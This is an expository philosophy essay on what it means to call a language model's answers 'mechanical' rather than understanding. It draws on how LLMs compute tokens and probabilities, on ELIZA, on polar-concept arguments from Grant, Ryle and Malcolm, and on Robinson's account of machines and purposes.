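# How to tell a mechanical response from an understanding one in AI systems

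## What calling an AI answer mechanical can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude use such models to answer questions that people type. When an answer is good, some people say that the program understood the question. Others call the answer "merely mechanical", usually meaning that nothing in the program grasped what the question was about.

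The Oxford English Dictionary gives "acting or performed without thought" as one sense of "mechanical", and Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, suggests that until about 1950 "machines can think" may simply have been a contradiction in terms. Most people no longer hear it that way, so calling an AI's answer mechanical has to mean more than that a machine gave it. As a criticism, it means that the system produced the answer without understanding, while an understanding response is one that depends on a grasp of what the question is about. But people often mean something else by the word, and an argument can shift from one sense to another without anybody noticing.

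When asked to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". One could say that it worked this out from the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. One could also say that it only produced a likely word, since "Austin" often appears in text near "capital" and "Dallas". The one-word answer fits both descriptions, and they may not compete. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that researchers who traced the activity inside this model found it passing from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, all in the course of calculating which word was likely to come next. The question is whether the model did nothing more than produce a likely word, and to judge that one has to know roughly how the answer came about.

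### How a language model produces an answer

The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291. The cuts need not follow the meaning. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3 treats "940" as a single token but splits "941" into "9" and "41", which explains much of why such models can make arithmetic mistakes.

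Each token number then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that the model has learned to associate with that token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the later ones. The vector for "bat" may start out with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. At the end of the stack the model has a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

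$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held three tokens, and "Austin" scored 5, "Houston" 3 and "Dallas" 1. Their probabilities would be 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The program picks a token, usually one with a high probability, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds.

How the model turns a question into scores depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers its layers multiply by and add. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance, and an algorithm, not a person, adjusts them during training. The model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference. This repeats billions of times. The largest version of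 Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The weights stay fixed after training, so a model doesn't learn anything about Dallas by answering a question about it, although the question's wording and any examples in it can change the output a great deal.

Training a model to predict the next token makes its text fluent but does not particularly favor true or useful text. Developers therefore train the model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Millière and Buckner describe in three stages. First, people rank several answers to the same prompt by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Developers then use the rankings to train a second model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model's weights so that it tends to produce answers with high scores.

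More recent "reasoning" models have had additional training in writing out a chain of steps before the final answer, and Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves results on tasks of logic and relations. Writing out the steps may help because the model calculates each token from the text so far, so it can use an intermediate result such as "Dallas is in Texas" once it has written it. But better results don't show that the written steps describe the model's internal computation. Rapaport retells an exchange with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who had asked ChatGPT why it used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós. ChatGPT replied that Vera is a feminine name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew that this was an explanation and not simply more statistical output. Fortnow granted that there was some circularity, but thought that the program was making a good effort.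 ChatGPT generated the stated reason by the same token-by-token process as the translation, so the reason alone can't establish how it produced the translation.

In the description "it only produced likely words", the meaning of "likely" depends on how the model was trained. For a model trained only to predict the next token, it means likely to follow in text of the sort people write. After training on human rankings, it no longer means quite that, because the weights now favour answers people prefer over answers that are merely common. The word "only" also implies that a model that works this way doesn't understand what it produces. Keller and Eisenmann quote the ethicist David Leslie, who argues that the models lack the basic capacities for semantics because they stitch strings of symbols together according to the probabilities of their co-occurrence. They reply that a simple training objective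 does not imply simple processing. Evolution "trains" animals for little more than staying alive and reproducing, yet animals guard territory and form social bonds. I think this reply shows that the inference fails, though it gives no reason to believe that any particular model understands anything.

### Five senses of "mechanical"

At least five different things can stand behind the word, each with an opposite of its own.

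| "Mechanical" means | Opposite | True of a language model? | True of a person? | What could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically caused | Produced by something non-physical | Yes | Yes, unless the mind is immaterial | Nothing in the answers themselves |
| Carried out by a computable procedure | Beyond any step-by-step procedure | Yes | On many views yes; unproven | A proof that some part of human thought is not computable |
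| Routine or rote | Flexible, fitted to the new case | Sometimes | Sometimes | Changing the question and comparing the answers |
| Working on the form of signs and not their meaning | Guided by what the signs are about | Disputed | Usually denied; some theories say yes of the underlying processing | Evidence about inner workings, plus an agreed account of meaning |
| Serving a purpose that belongs to someone else | Serving a purpose of one's own | Largely yes; disputed whether wholly | Often, but not always | Evidence of stable goals, plus an agreed account of what makes a goal one's own |

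The physical sense is the easiest to deal with. Computer hardware consists of logic gates that follow simple rules, so the answer "Austin" had entirely physical causes, as does the same answer from a Texan. Rapaport compares the claim that human cognition is nothing but the firing of neurons with the claim that a language model's output is nothing but statistical prediction. Anyone who thinks the claim about prediction rules out understanding in the model has to explain why the claim about neurons doesn't rule it out in people. A dualist, who holds that thought belongs to an immaterial mind, has an explanation, but it rests on a theory of the human mind and would apply to any machine, however well it answers questions.

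Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because its workings can also be described in simpler terms. A piano, for example, can be described as a set of hammers that hit strings, but it still produces harmony. They allow that a critic could show that a system of hammers and strings (or of matrix multiplications) could not have the ability in question. Showing this takes evidence or an argument beyond the simpler description.

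Logicians use "mechanical" for a procedure that consists of explicit steps and leaves nothing to judgement. Alan Turing made the idea precise in 1936 with what people now call the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. A procedure is computable if such a device could carry it out. Turing showed that some tasks are not computable, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop running. A language model's calculations are computable because they are a long series of matrix multiplications, sometimes followed by a random draw. In this sense, "mechanical" is a neutral term that also applies to people who follow such procedures. Rapaport notes that the word "computer" in Turing's 1936 paper referred only to human beings.

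Whether all human thought is computable remains open. Rapaport argues that AI would fall short of its aim only if someone showed that some essential part of cognition is not computable, and that no argument to that effect has won general acceptance. He cites as a disputed case Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's 2023 argument that no mathematics now known could model all human thought. An earlier dissenter, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, held that human thought does not reduce to logical functions. *The Limits of Computation* revisits his *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) in light of ChatGPT. Even if the dissenters are right, it would take a further argument to show that the non-computable part is at work when a person names the capital of Texas, or does anything else we would ordinarily count as understanding a question. So I don't see how computability alone could distinguish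 a mechanical answer from an understanding one.

The rote sense of "mechanical" is the first that gives us something to look for. A response is rote if a cue sets it off whether or not it fits, as when a child recites the seven times table but can't say how many days there are in three weeks. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew much the same distinction between habit and intelligence. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Turing says that the point of a viva, or oral exam, is to find out whether a candidate understands the subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". "Rote" describes a response rather than the one who gives it, since the same person can recite one answer and think out the next.

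Language models can recite. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which deep neural networks memorised random labels for millions of data points, where there was no principle to learn. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, an imaginary system that stores a ready-made response to anything a questioner might say. A student who copies out an answer key found online is doing something similar. Millière and Buckner propose taking mere recitation as the null hypothesis about language models and seeing whether the evidence refutes it. They think the models sometimes regurgitate but can also combine patterns from their training into something new.

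In the Dallas case, one could ask the same question about El Paso, then about a Texas hamlet that no quiz has paired with Austin, and then about Dallas in a story where Texas has moved its capital to Waco. If the answer is still Austin for the first two and changes to Waco for the third, "rote" is the wrong word for these answers, though they may have other faults.

The dispute gets harder with the formal sense, in which a response is mechanical if the system works on the shapes of signs and ignores what they stand for. The philosopher John Searle based the best-known argument against machine understanding on this idea. The obvious argument for applying it to language models is that they calculate with token numbers, and some tokens are fragments like "appiness" that mean nothing. But Keller and Eisenmann describe the vectors as encoding possible meanings, which the context then narrows down.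 If the vector for "bat" changes in the right way when the talk turns to baseball, people who agree about every number in the calculation can still disagree about whether the model is responding to form or to meaning.

The claim that an AI's answer is mechanical has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that each step of the processing depends on the form of the signs. This is true of every computer, and on one influential theory it is also true of the mind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued in 1976 that a system that manipulates symbols has what it needs for general intelligent action. The strong version is that nothing about the response depends, even indirectly, on what the signs are about. Only the strong version amounts to a lack of understanding, and it doesn't follow from the weak version without further argument.

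Finally, people call something mechanical because it serves a purpose that isn't its own, as a tin opener does. The philosopher Robinson gives purposes a central place in the contrast between machines and people, and some linguists hold that using language at all requires an intention to communicate. A language model's developers choose its training objective, human raters supply the preferences and the user supplies the task, so the model seems to have little purpose of its own. But the same comparison with evolution complicates this argument. People did not choose the ends that natural selection built into them either, and Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that language models, too, come to pursue intermediate objectives that nobody specified. Whether any such objective belongs to the model depends on what it means to own a purpose.

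Acting on someone else's purposes is also compatible with understanding. A court interpreter says what other people want to say, for their reasons, and would be useless if she didn't understand it. Having someone else's purposes may matter for other reasons, such as responsibility, but a critic who concludes from it that an AI doesn't understand has to explain why that follows.

### ELIZA

One early program was mechanical in all five senses, yet some users thought it understood them. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold typed conversations. Its rules came in a separate file called a script. The most famous script made it imitate a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly turned a patient's remarks back into questions.

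ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for taking the sentence apart and for building a reply from the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA would find "you" and "me", take the words between them, and insert them into a stock phrase to get "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum compares this to a foreigner who understands only "I am" in a sentence and politely asks "How long have you been", followed by the rest of what he heard. This works "independently of the meaning of BLAH", where BLAH is whatever the speaker said after "I am". Keywords were also ranked. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", so the program could ask who in particular the speaker was thinking of. ELIZA rotated through each keyword's templates to avoid repeating itself too soon. The largest keyword dictionary anyone had tried held about 50 words.

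In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman tells ELIZA early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later, she types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The question reads like a therapist's insight, but it is the crudest move in the exchange. When "my" was the top-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program could save a reworded copy. When a later input contained no keyword, as with "Bullies", it could print the oldest saved copy.

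The psychiatric setting also helped ELIZA seem to understand. Weizenbaum explains that if you tell a psychiatrist you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users likewise attributed knowledge and purpose to a program that had neither. Rapaport describes a user who played Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA and got a new idea about the play when two of the program's stock remarks happened to appear one after the other.

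Weizenbaum reports that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he doesn't say how many or how he tested them. In the most famous anecdote, his secretary, who had watched him build the program, tried it and after a few sentences asked him to leave the room. Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* has a similar story from Stanford, where the visiting computer scientist Yershov confided his worries about his wife and children to a program of the same type while others looked on. Both knew they were typing to a machine. Their stories show how readily a person will open up to a program that returns the right sort of question, but not that either of them believed it understood.

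The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares several versions of the published conversation and finds that the woman's lines differ between them and that someone tidied up the text before publication. The program's lines are better supported. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers got the original code running again and, using the 1966 script, reproduced the published responses except in two places.

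Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA kept up "the illusion of understanding with so little machinery". He proposed judging understanding by whether the subject can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, a stricter test than whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA discarded nearly all of its input, so it had nothing to draw conclusions from.

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum, drawing on a remark by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, observes that people find a program intelligent for as long as they can't see how it gets its results. Once they see it, they feel a little cheated and call the same behaviour "merely mechanical". Used this way, the word reflects what the observer has learned, so people would apply it to any process once they saw how it worked, including whatever goes on in a brain.

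ELIZA's case is at least partly different, because its particular rules count against it, not the mere fact that it ran on rules. Under those rules, the program would have asked "How long have you been BLAH" whatever BLAH was, so its question did not depend on what the patient had said about herself. A different set of rules might have shown that the question did depend on what she had said.

ELIZA is mechanical in every sense of the word, so it is a poor standard for judging language models, which may be mechanical in some senses but not others. In April 2024, Shrager put the models of the day close to ELIZA because they lose their way as soon as a conversation takes a new direction. That claim is about rote behaviour, and later models could make it out of date. Whether or not it holds, it gives little evidence about whether a model is mechanical in the formal sense or has purposes.

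### Why consciousness is a separate question

People often confuse understanding with consciousness, and the word "machine" can add to the confusion. In a 1952 discussion that Rapaport quotes, the philosopher Wolfe Mays described the usual idea of a machine as something that lacks consciousness, intelligence and will. Asking whether an answer shows understanding means asking whether it would have changed appropriately if the question had been about something else. Consciousness is a separate matter of whether the system feels or experiences anything, as a newborn baby in pain presumably does, even though it understands no questions.

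Whether understanding requires experience is more contested. Some philosophers hold that real understanding must be conscious. That thesis needs an argument, because consciousness isn't part of what "understand" means when a teacher asks whether a pupil understood a question. The teacher settles that by asking another question. Rapaport leaves felt experience out of the group of terms he discusses (thinking, understanding, intelligence).

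The evidence about consciousness also differs from the evidence about understanding. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) treats consciousness as a separate question and estimates its probability under a range of theoretical stances. It uses ELIZA to check whether the stances that favour consciousness in language models would also favour it in any program that sounds faintly human. From a starting probability of one in six, every stance ended up strongly against consciousness in ELIZA, and the highest probability was 0.03. The template with BLAH in it is enough to show that ELIZA did not understand its patients, and it would be enough even if the probability of consciousness had come out high.

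## Whether "merely mechanical" needs something non-mechanical to contrast with

People who call a language model's answers mechanical often mean all of them, including the good ones. This is a stronger claim than calling one answer mechanical. A teacher who says a pupil merely recited one answer can usually point to another that the pupil worked out. A critic who calls all of a model's answers mechanical can't point to a contrasting answer from the same model, which raises the question of whether "mechanical" still means anything.

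In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers thought that some words, called polar terms, work in pairs of opposites, such as "genuine" and "counterfeit", and that each word has meaning only through its contrast with the other. Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, named this idea the polar principle and attacked it. If the principle holds and "mechanical" is a polar term, the charge that language models are merely mechanical might fail before anyone has examined a model. The principle is too weak to defeat the charge this way, but a critic still has to add something to the charge before anyone can test it.

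### Malcolm's vague words and Ryle's coins

Grant found the clearest statement of the principle in Norman Malcolm's "Moore and Ordinary Language" (1942). Malcolm imagines a philosopher who announces that all words are really vague. If everyone agreed and stopped calling any word clear, "vague" would have to cover the words once called clear as well. Malcolm argues that it couldn't, because the contrast with "clear" was essential to its meaning. People would drop "vague" as useless and then need a new pair of words for the difference that "vague" and "clear" used to mark, so the reform would have gained them nothing.

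"Mechanical" could stop marking a contrast in the same way. Suppose people agreed to call every answer mechanical, whoever gave it. The child who recites the seven times table and the child who works out how many days there are in three weeks would both have answered mechanically. Their teacher would still see a difference between them and would need another word for it.

Ryle (1954), in *Dilemmas*, makes a similar point with money, arguing against philosophers who reason that our senses sometimes deceive us, so perhaps they always do. In a country without coins, he says, counterfeiters have nothing to copy. Somebody there could hand out decorated brass discs, but they wouldn't be false coins. In a country that does have coins, the forgeries might be so good that a citizen suspects every coin he receives. But he can't suppose that all coins are counterfeit, because there has to be an answer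 to the question "Counterfeits of what?"

Ryle then looks at how people discover mistakes. A man miscounts the chairs in a room three times, and somebody finds the mistake by counting them correctly. A proof-reader who has missed a misprint learns of it from someone who saw it. Ryle thinks we can call something a mistake only because people sometimes get that sort of thing right.

Somebody who wanted to defend language models could turn all this into an argument:

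1. When people apply "mechanical" and "understanding" to answers, they use them as polar terms.
2. A polar term has meaning only if its opposite applies to something.
3. The critic claims that every answer a language model gives is mechanical.
4. If he is right, "understanding" applies to no answer that a language model gives.
5. So "mechanical" has no meaning in his claim, and the claim is empty.

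The inference from step 4 to step 5 fails. Premise 2 requires that "understanding" apply to something, and step 4 rules out only the members of one class. To reach the conclusion, the defender needs a much stronger premise, that a polar term applied to a class has meaning only if its opposite applies to something in that class.

People sort a chatbot's replies into thoughtful and canned ones, but that habit can't show that any of the replies involved thought. The defender might go further and argue that some models do understand, because people regularly say that a chatbot understood them and an established way of speaking must be correct at least some of the time. Grant quotes a 1951 article in which C. D. Rollins says something close to this about established linguistic practices in general. Grant answers that "honest broker" is an established phrase too, so by this reasoning there would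 have to be honest brokers.

### How much contrast a word needs

The polar principle has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest requires that the contrast be intelligible, so that people can say what an understanding answer would be like. A stronger version requires that somebody has at some time given an understanding answer. The strongest requires an instance in the class under discussion, so here a language model must have given at least one such answer.

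Grant's best example targets the strictest demand. Suppose art historians discover that Vermeer painted none of the pictures that museums attribute to him. "Genuine Vermeer" would then apply to nothing. On the polar principle, "false Vermeer" would lose its meaning as well, and the historians could not report what they had found. That is absurd, since anyone could understand the report. Grant explains that it makes sense because people also use "genuine" and "false" of banknotes, antiques and aristocrats, and the words get their meaning from those uses.

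Grant uses "false Vermeer" to mean a picture by someone else, not a forgery. A forger of Vermeers needs Vermeers to imitate, so Ryle's question would come up again for forgeries. Grant thinks the example of coins is misleading because "counterfeit" has no wider use than copying coins.

"Mechanical" is more like "false" than like "counterfeit", because using it requires only knowing what the opposite would be. People call a drilled salute, a mumbled prayer or a bored clerk's apology mechanical, and they know what it would be for someone to mean the apology. So "every answer this model gives is mechanical" makes sense if people supply the contrast. Even a critic who prefers Ryle's word "counterfeit" can say that the model's answers are counterfeits of the answers people give when they understand the question. All of one model's answers can be counterfeit in this sense, just as all the coins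 in one drawer can be, even though not all the coins in a country can.

Readers therefore need to know which class the critic is talking about. Grant points out that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made this kind of mistake. Berlin complained that the early positivists turned all propositions into propositions about the future, which left "the future" with nothing to contrast with. Grant replies that they said this only of factual propositions, because later evidence could always overturn them, and contrasted these with propositions like "7 + 5 = 12". Anyone who takes "all this model's answers are mechanical" to mean "all answers are mechanical" misreads the critic in the same way.

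The demand for real instances somewhere is little more convincing. Grant imagines a world in which every surface is either flat or concave and nobody has ever thought of a convex one. According to the polar principle, the inhabitants couldn't have a word for concave surfaces. Grant says they obviously could. They would contrast "concave" with "flat" and apply it to exactly the surfaces we do. A word has to contrast with something, but that needn't be its usual opposite.

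For "understanding", this demand hardly matters in practice, because anybody who follows the critic's complaint has already understood something. But Grant also asks what an inhabitant of his invented world would say on seeing a convex surface for the first time. Someone for whom "flat" means only "not concave" will call it flat, while someone who has learned to recognise flat surfaces as such will realise that he doesn't know what to call it. Grant compares this to a child who grows up in a room where everything is red or blue and then sees something yellow outside.

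Language models may have put the rest of us in the child's position. Until recently, people learned to tell mechanical answers from understanding ones by listening to other people, and perhaps by trying simple programs such as ELIZA. Someone for whom "mechanical" means "not done the way a person who understands would do it" will apply the word to a language model as soon as he hears about tokens and weights, without examining its answers. Someone who has learned to spot rote answers by the way they stay the same when the question changes may examine the model's answers and find that they don't fit that description, but don't quite fit his idea of understanding either, so he is less sure what to call them.

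The mildest demand, that the contrast be intelligible, still holds. Nobody can understand the charge that an answer lacks understanding without some idea of what understanding would be. Grant even agrees with Ryle that a mistake nobody could discover, even in principle, would not be a mistake. Something similar seems true of mechanical answers. If a critic says that a model's answer would be mechanical even if it matched a person's in what it said, in how it would have changed with the question, and in every relevant respect of how it came about, then the word "mechanical" no longer distinguishes anything. The critic could make the weaker claim that two answers can read the same but come about differently. Similarly, a picture can look exactly like a Vermeer although someone else painted it, and historians sometimes learn this from documents when they can't tell from the paint.

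Other philosophers attacked the argument from contrast under other names. Ernest Gellner called it the contrast theory of meaning and counted it among the fallacies of ordinary-language philosophy in *Words and Things* (1959). John Passmore discussed it as the argument from excluded opposites in *Philosophical Reasoning* (1961). Suppose a society sorts deaths into natural ones and ones caused by witchcraft. Somebody who discovers that all deaths are natural tells its members something important by showing that one of their two categories is empty. But if "natural death" needed real deaths by witchcraft to contrast with, the phrase could be meaningful only if witchcraft had killed people.

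*Excluded-Opposite Arguments* (1981), a doctoral dissertation, criticizes Grant and Passmore for not separating two arguments. The strong form, illustrated by Ryle's coins, holds that a general claim has meaning only if the class it covers contains an actual exception. The weak form requires only a conceivable exception. Malcolm, for example, thought the claim that no empirical statement is certain was trivial unless an empirical statement could possibly be certain. According to the dissertation, Grant and Passmore's objections mostly apply to the strong form. This seems right about the Vermeers, since it is easy to conceive of Vermeer having painted them. The Vermeers therefore don't help a critic who can't conceive of a language model giving an answer he wouldn't call mechanical.

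### Suppositions, and the claim that all thinking is mechanical

Grant also separates asserting something from wondering about it. Even if "We are always dreaming" were nonsense as an assertion, he says, it might still make sense to ask whether we are. Someone who only raises the possibility can use "dream" in its everyday sense. Similarly, one can ask whether every answer a model has given so far was mechanical, and use "mechanical" in the same sense as when describing a schoolchild's answers. Millière and Buckner's null hypothesis, that a model is merely reciting until there is evidence otherwise, is a supposition of this kind, and it would be a reasonable starting point even if the polar principle were true.

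In "We may be always dreaming", Grant finds several worries mixed together. One is that no decisive test tells dreaming from waking. Grant answers that plenty of good distinctions lack a decisive test. For example, men are bald or not bald, although there is no standard criterion for baldness and some heads are borderline. Another worry is that one side of the distinction happens to be empty, which is a matter for evidence. A third is the logical point that there is no contradiction in putting everything on one side. People mix up the same worries when they ask whether a model's answers may all be mechanical. The lack of a single decisive test is a practical nuisance, but it gives no reason to think that the difference is unreal or that every answer is mechanical.

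Some people go further than the critic of AI and say that all thinking, including human thinking, is mechanical. That leaves no non-mechanical thinking to supply the contrast. Grant doesn't think even this claim has to be nonsense, because it may be a way of drawing an analogy. He restates Descartes' worry about dreaming as the question of whether some kind of awareness stands to waking life as waking life stands to dreams, to which a mystic might well answer yes.

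His other example is closer to the case of AI. He concedes that "everything is material" is meaningless if "material" keeps its ordinary sense and has nothing to contrast with. But a philosopher who says it may mean that the laws of psychology will turn out to be special cases of the laws of physics and chemistry. That claim could be true, and it presupposes that there are mental events for the laws to cover.

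"All thinking is mechanical" can mean, for instance, that some computable procedure underlies every human thought. Someone who believes this still needs to distinguish a child who recites an answer from one who works it out, and needs the same distinction for a model's answers. They also can't use "mechanical" in this sense as a criticism of AI alone, because on this view people are mechanical even when they understand.

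### What the critic has to add

If the contrast is with people, the critic has to say what people do differently. It isn't enough to say that people understand and models don't, because that only repeats the charge. The difference also can't just be that a person gave one answer and a program gave the other, because then the claim would be true of every possible model, and no answer, however good, could count against it.

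The weak form of the argument asks the critic to describe an answer from a language model that he would not call mechanical, even if he is sure that no model will ever give one. This request is useful because it identifies critics who have built "not done by a computer" into their meaning of "understand". *Excluded-Opposite Arguments* sensibly restricts it to claims that are true by definition alone and don't belong to a theory. A critic who argues that a system trained only on text can never connect words with things may also be unable to conceive of an exception, but he has a theory that other people can examine.

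People also answer by rote, which narrows down what the difference could be. A child who rattles off the seven times table is alive and conscious, has neurons and a body, and probably wants to please her teacher. Her answer is still mechanical, so what it lacks can't be any of these. A critic who calls a model's answers mechanical because the model has no body is using the word in a different sense from the one that applies to the child. A body may still be necessary for understanding without being sufficient, but the critic needs a separate argument for that, because the contrast between reciting and thinking doesn't establish it.

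In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin asked which word in a pair of opposites carries the definite sense. He thought that with "real" it was the negative word, though one would expect the positive. To know what someone means by "a real duck", we have to know what they are ruling out, which might be a decoy, a toy or a picture. Grant had made a similar list a few years earlier, in which a real friend is not a sycophant and a real oasis is not a mirage.

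People often say "really understood" to rule out particular failings. A teacher who says that a pupil really understood the question may mean that he didn't copy the answer, guess it, or learn it by heart. If the phrase does no more than this, "mechanical" is the term with the definite meaning, and anyone can ask the critic which failing he has in mind. Each failing can then be checked for, copying by looking for the source and learning by heart by changing the question. An answer that passed every check would count as understanding, because there would be no failing left for "really" to rule out.

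The other possibility is that "understanding" is the definite word. It means a grasp of what the question is about, and "mechanical" only marks the absence of that grasp. An answer could then pass every check on the teacher's list and still lack understanding, and the critic would have to say what was missing. This view has some merit, since "understand" surely has more content than "real". But people sometimes switch from one view to the other in the middle of an argument. Someone who says that a model only recites has made a definite accusation, which evidence could refute. If it does, and he replies that the model still doesn't *really* understand, he now has to describe what the model lacks, which his first accusation didn't require.

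The first premise of the defender's argument, that the two words are opposites, is also open to doubt, because it depends on how one defines them. Alfano, in *A Danger of Definition; Polar Predicates in Metaethics*, discusses a case from Plato's *Euthyphro* in which a pair of definitions lets the same thing be both pious and impious. Euthyphro revises his definition so that a thing is pious only if all the gods love it, and the impious presumably becomes what none of them love. This removes the overlap, but anything that only some of the gods love is then neither pious nor impious.

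"Mechanical" and "understanding" can both describe the same response. If "mechanical" means only that a computable procedure produced the answer, the answer might also depend on understanding the question, unless someone shows that no computable procedure can amount to understanding.

### Robinson on users and machines

In "How to Tell Your Friends from Machines", published in *Mind* in 1972, the philosopher Guy Robinson argues that "machine" and "intelligence" apply under conflicting conditions, so "machine intelligence" is a muddle. His book *Philosophy and Mystification* (1998) includes the paper as a chapter, along with a later essay on artificial intelligence. Robinson writes about intelligence, while this section is mostly about understanding, but his argument would work the same way for either.

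Robinson begins by doubting that anyone is really asking the question. A woman once rang a television company to say that her set was watching her and trying to get something out of her. The officer who took the call didn't need to weigh her evidence. People can see a telephone as menacing or a carved pillar as groaning under the weight of a porch, but they keep such thoughts apart from practical life, and no architect would use them to calculate a load. Robinson says that someone who seriously lived by the belief that machines are intelligent would strike us as mad. According to a later footnote, in a 1979 review of Margaret Boden's *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977), the paper was not accusing anyone of madness.

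This part of the paper is out of date. Robinson could write in 1972 that no legal, moral or practical decision depended on the answer. Now someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine has a practical reason to wonder whether it understood the question, even if she has no inclination to treat the program as a friend.

The main argument starts from Robinson's view that a machine is, roughly, a useful artefact, which gets its purpose from whoever made it or uses it. Neither the material nor the arrangement of the parts makes something a machine. People have built computing devices out of wood, bone and ivory, and a man with an artificial arm is no more of a machine than he was before. When he uses the arm to make a rude gesture, nobody explains the gesture by hydraulics. A sculptor may weld gears and levers into a work of art, which becomes a machine only when a buyer finds that it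 can do some job for him.

English is misleading here, because people "have purposes" too. Robinson objects to the argument that, since we call a person's behaviour intelligent when it serves his purpose, we should call a machine's behaviour intelligent when it serves the machine's purpose. Every machine that works properly serves its purpose, so calling a machine intelligent would mean only that it was in working order, and room thermostats, the ballcocks in lavatory cisterns and perhaps boomerangs would all be intelligent.

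Robinson therefore distinguishes imposed purposes from primary ones. A thing has an imposed purpose when someone uses it for something. His toothbrush is for cleaning teeth because he cleans his teeth with it, and it has another purpose when he cleans his typewriter keys with it. If people found a better way to clean their teeth and no other job for toothbrushes, it would have no purpose. A purpose is primary if it belongs in the first place to a being that can use other things to pursue it. For Robinson, an intelligent being is one that can have primary purposes and use things as instruments, and a machine is what such a being uses.

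Robinson concludes that no machine is intelligent, but he adds that we might one day admit something made of glass, wires and plastic to the community of intelligent, tool-using beings, and would then have to stop calling it a machine. This removes most of the force of his conclusion. No bachelor is married, by definition, but any bachelor may marry and so stop being a bachelor. Likewise, we learn little from "no machine is intelligent" about what a device we now call a machine may be able to do. The claim is clearly true by definition, and according to the weak form of the argument from contrast, such claims are trivial.

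Robinson comes close to the polar principle himself when he answers a sceptic who asks how we know that there are any intelligent beings. He says that if there were none, there would be no machines either, because of how the two concepts are connected. This is correct on his definitions, because a machine is something used, and nothing can be used without a user. The argument doesn't depend on "machine" needing an opposite, and it doesn't show that a machine can't itself be a user.

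Robinson compares user and used with father and son, and observes that the same man can be both, though not in relation to the same transaction. He also says that people can be used much as machinery can. If the crews who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima did not clearly know what they were carrying, he writes, they were being used in that way to the extent of their ignorance. The crews were still intelligent beings. So the fact that people use a language model for their own purposes doesn't by itself show that it has no primary purposes.

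It is harder to say what would show that a machine had purposes of its own. Robinson argues that if somebody had blackmailed him into giving a lecture, the purpose of giving it would still have been his own, because it would have been a particular case of a purpose he already had, which was to avoid exposure. A language model that calls a calculator program to finish a sum is using a tool in the ordinary sense. On Robinson's test, we would have to ask whether finishing the sum is a particular case of a purpose the model already had, or whether the purpose belongs entirely to the person who typed in the sum. That is a reasonable question about purposes, but the answer wouldn't tell us whether the model understood the sum.

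The later essay, "Fool's Intelligence", first published in 1982, makes an argument that would settle more if it worked. Robinson says that a made object shows its maker's intelligence. The maker couldn't have given it an intelligence of its own, because any intelligence the maker put there would be the maker's. He concludes that simulated intelligence is like fool's gold, and would be even if it passed every known test. He thinks that human beings made themselves intelligent over thousands of years of practice, and that nobody can do this for someone else.

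But Robinson also holds that the artefact proper consists only of the features that its maker intended and brought about by skill. Any others are accidental, and the maker can't take credit for them. This fits a clock better than a language model. The developers intend the model to answer questions well, and they choose how to train it, but an algorithm sets the weights, and nobody planned the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. By Robinson's rule, that route doesn't display the developers' intelligence. He could call the route accidental, but he would then need another reason to say that it involves no intelligence at all.

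He also offers no way to find out. He refuses to give behavioural criteria, and he objects to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, because he thinks it makes its players into behaviourists. He says that a list of tests drawn up in advance would only help the makers of androids deceive us. In his view, when we decide that something is intelligent, we are settling our whole human relation to it, and what behaviour towards it would be right, rather than recording that it has passed a test.

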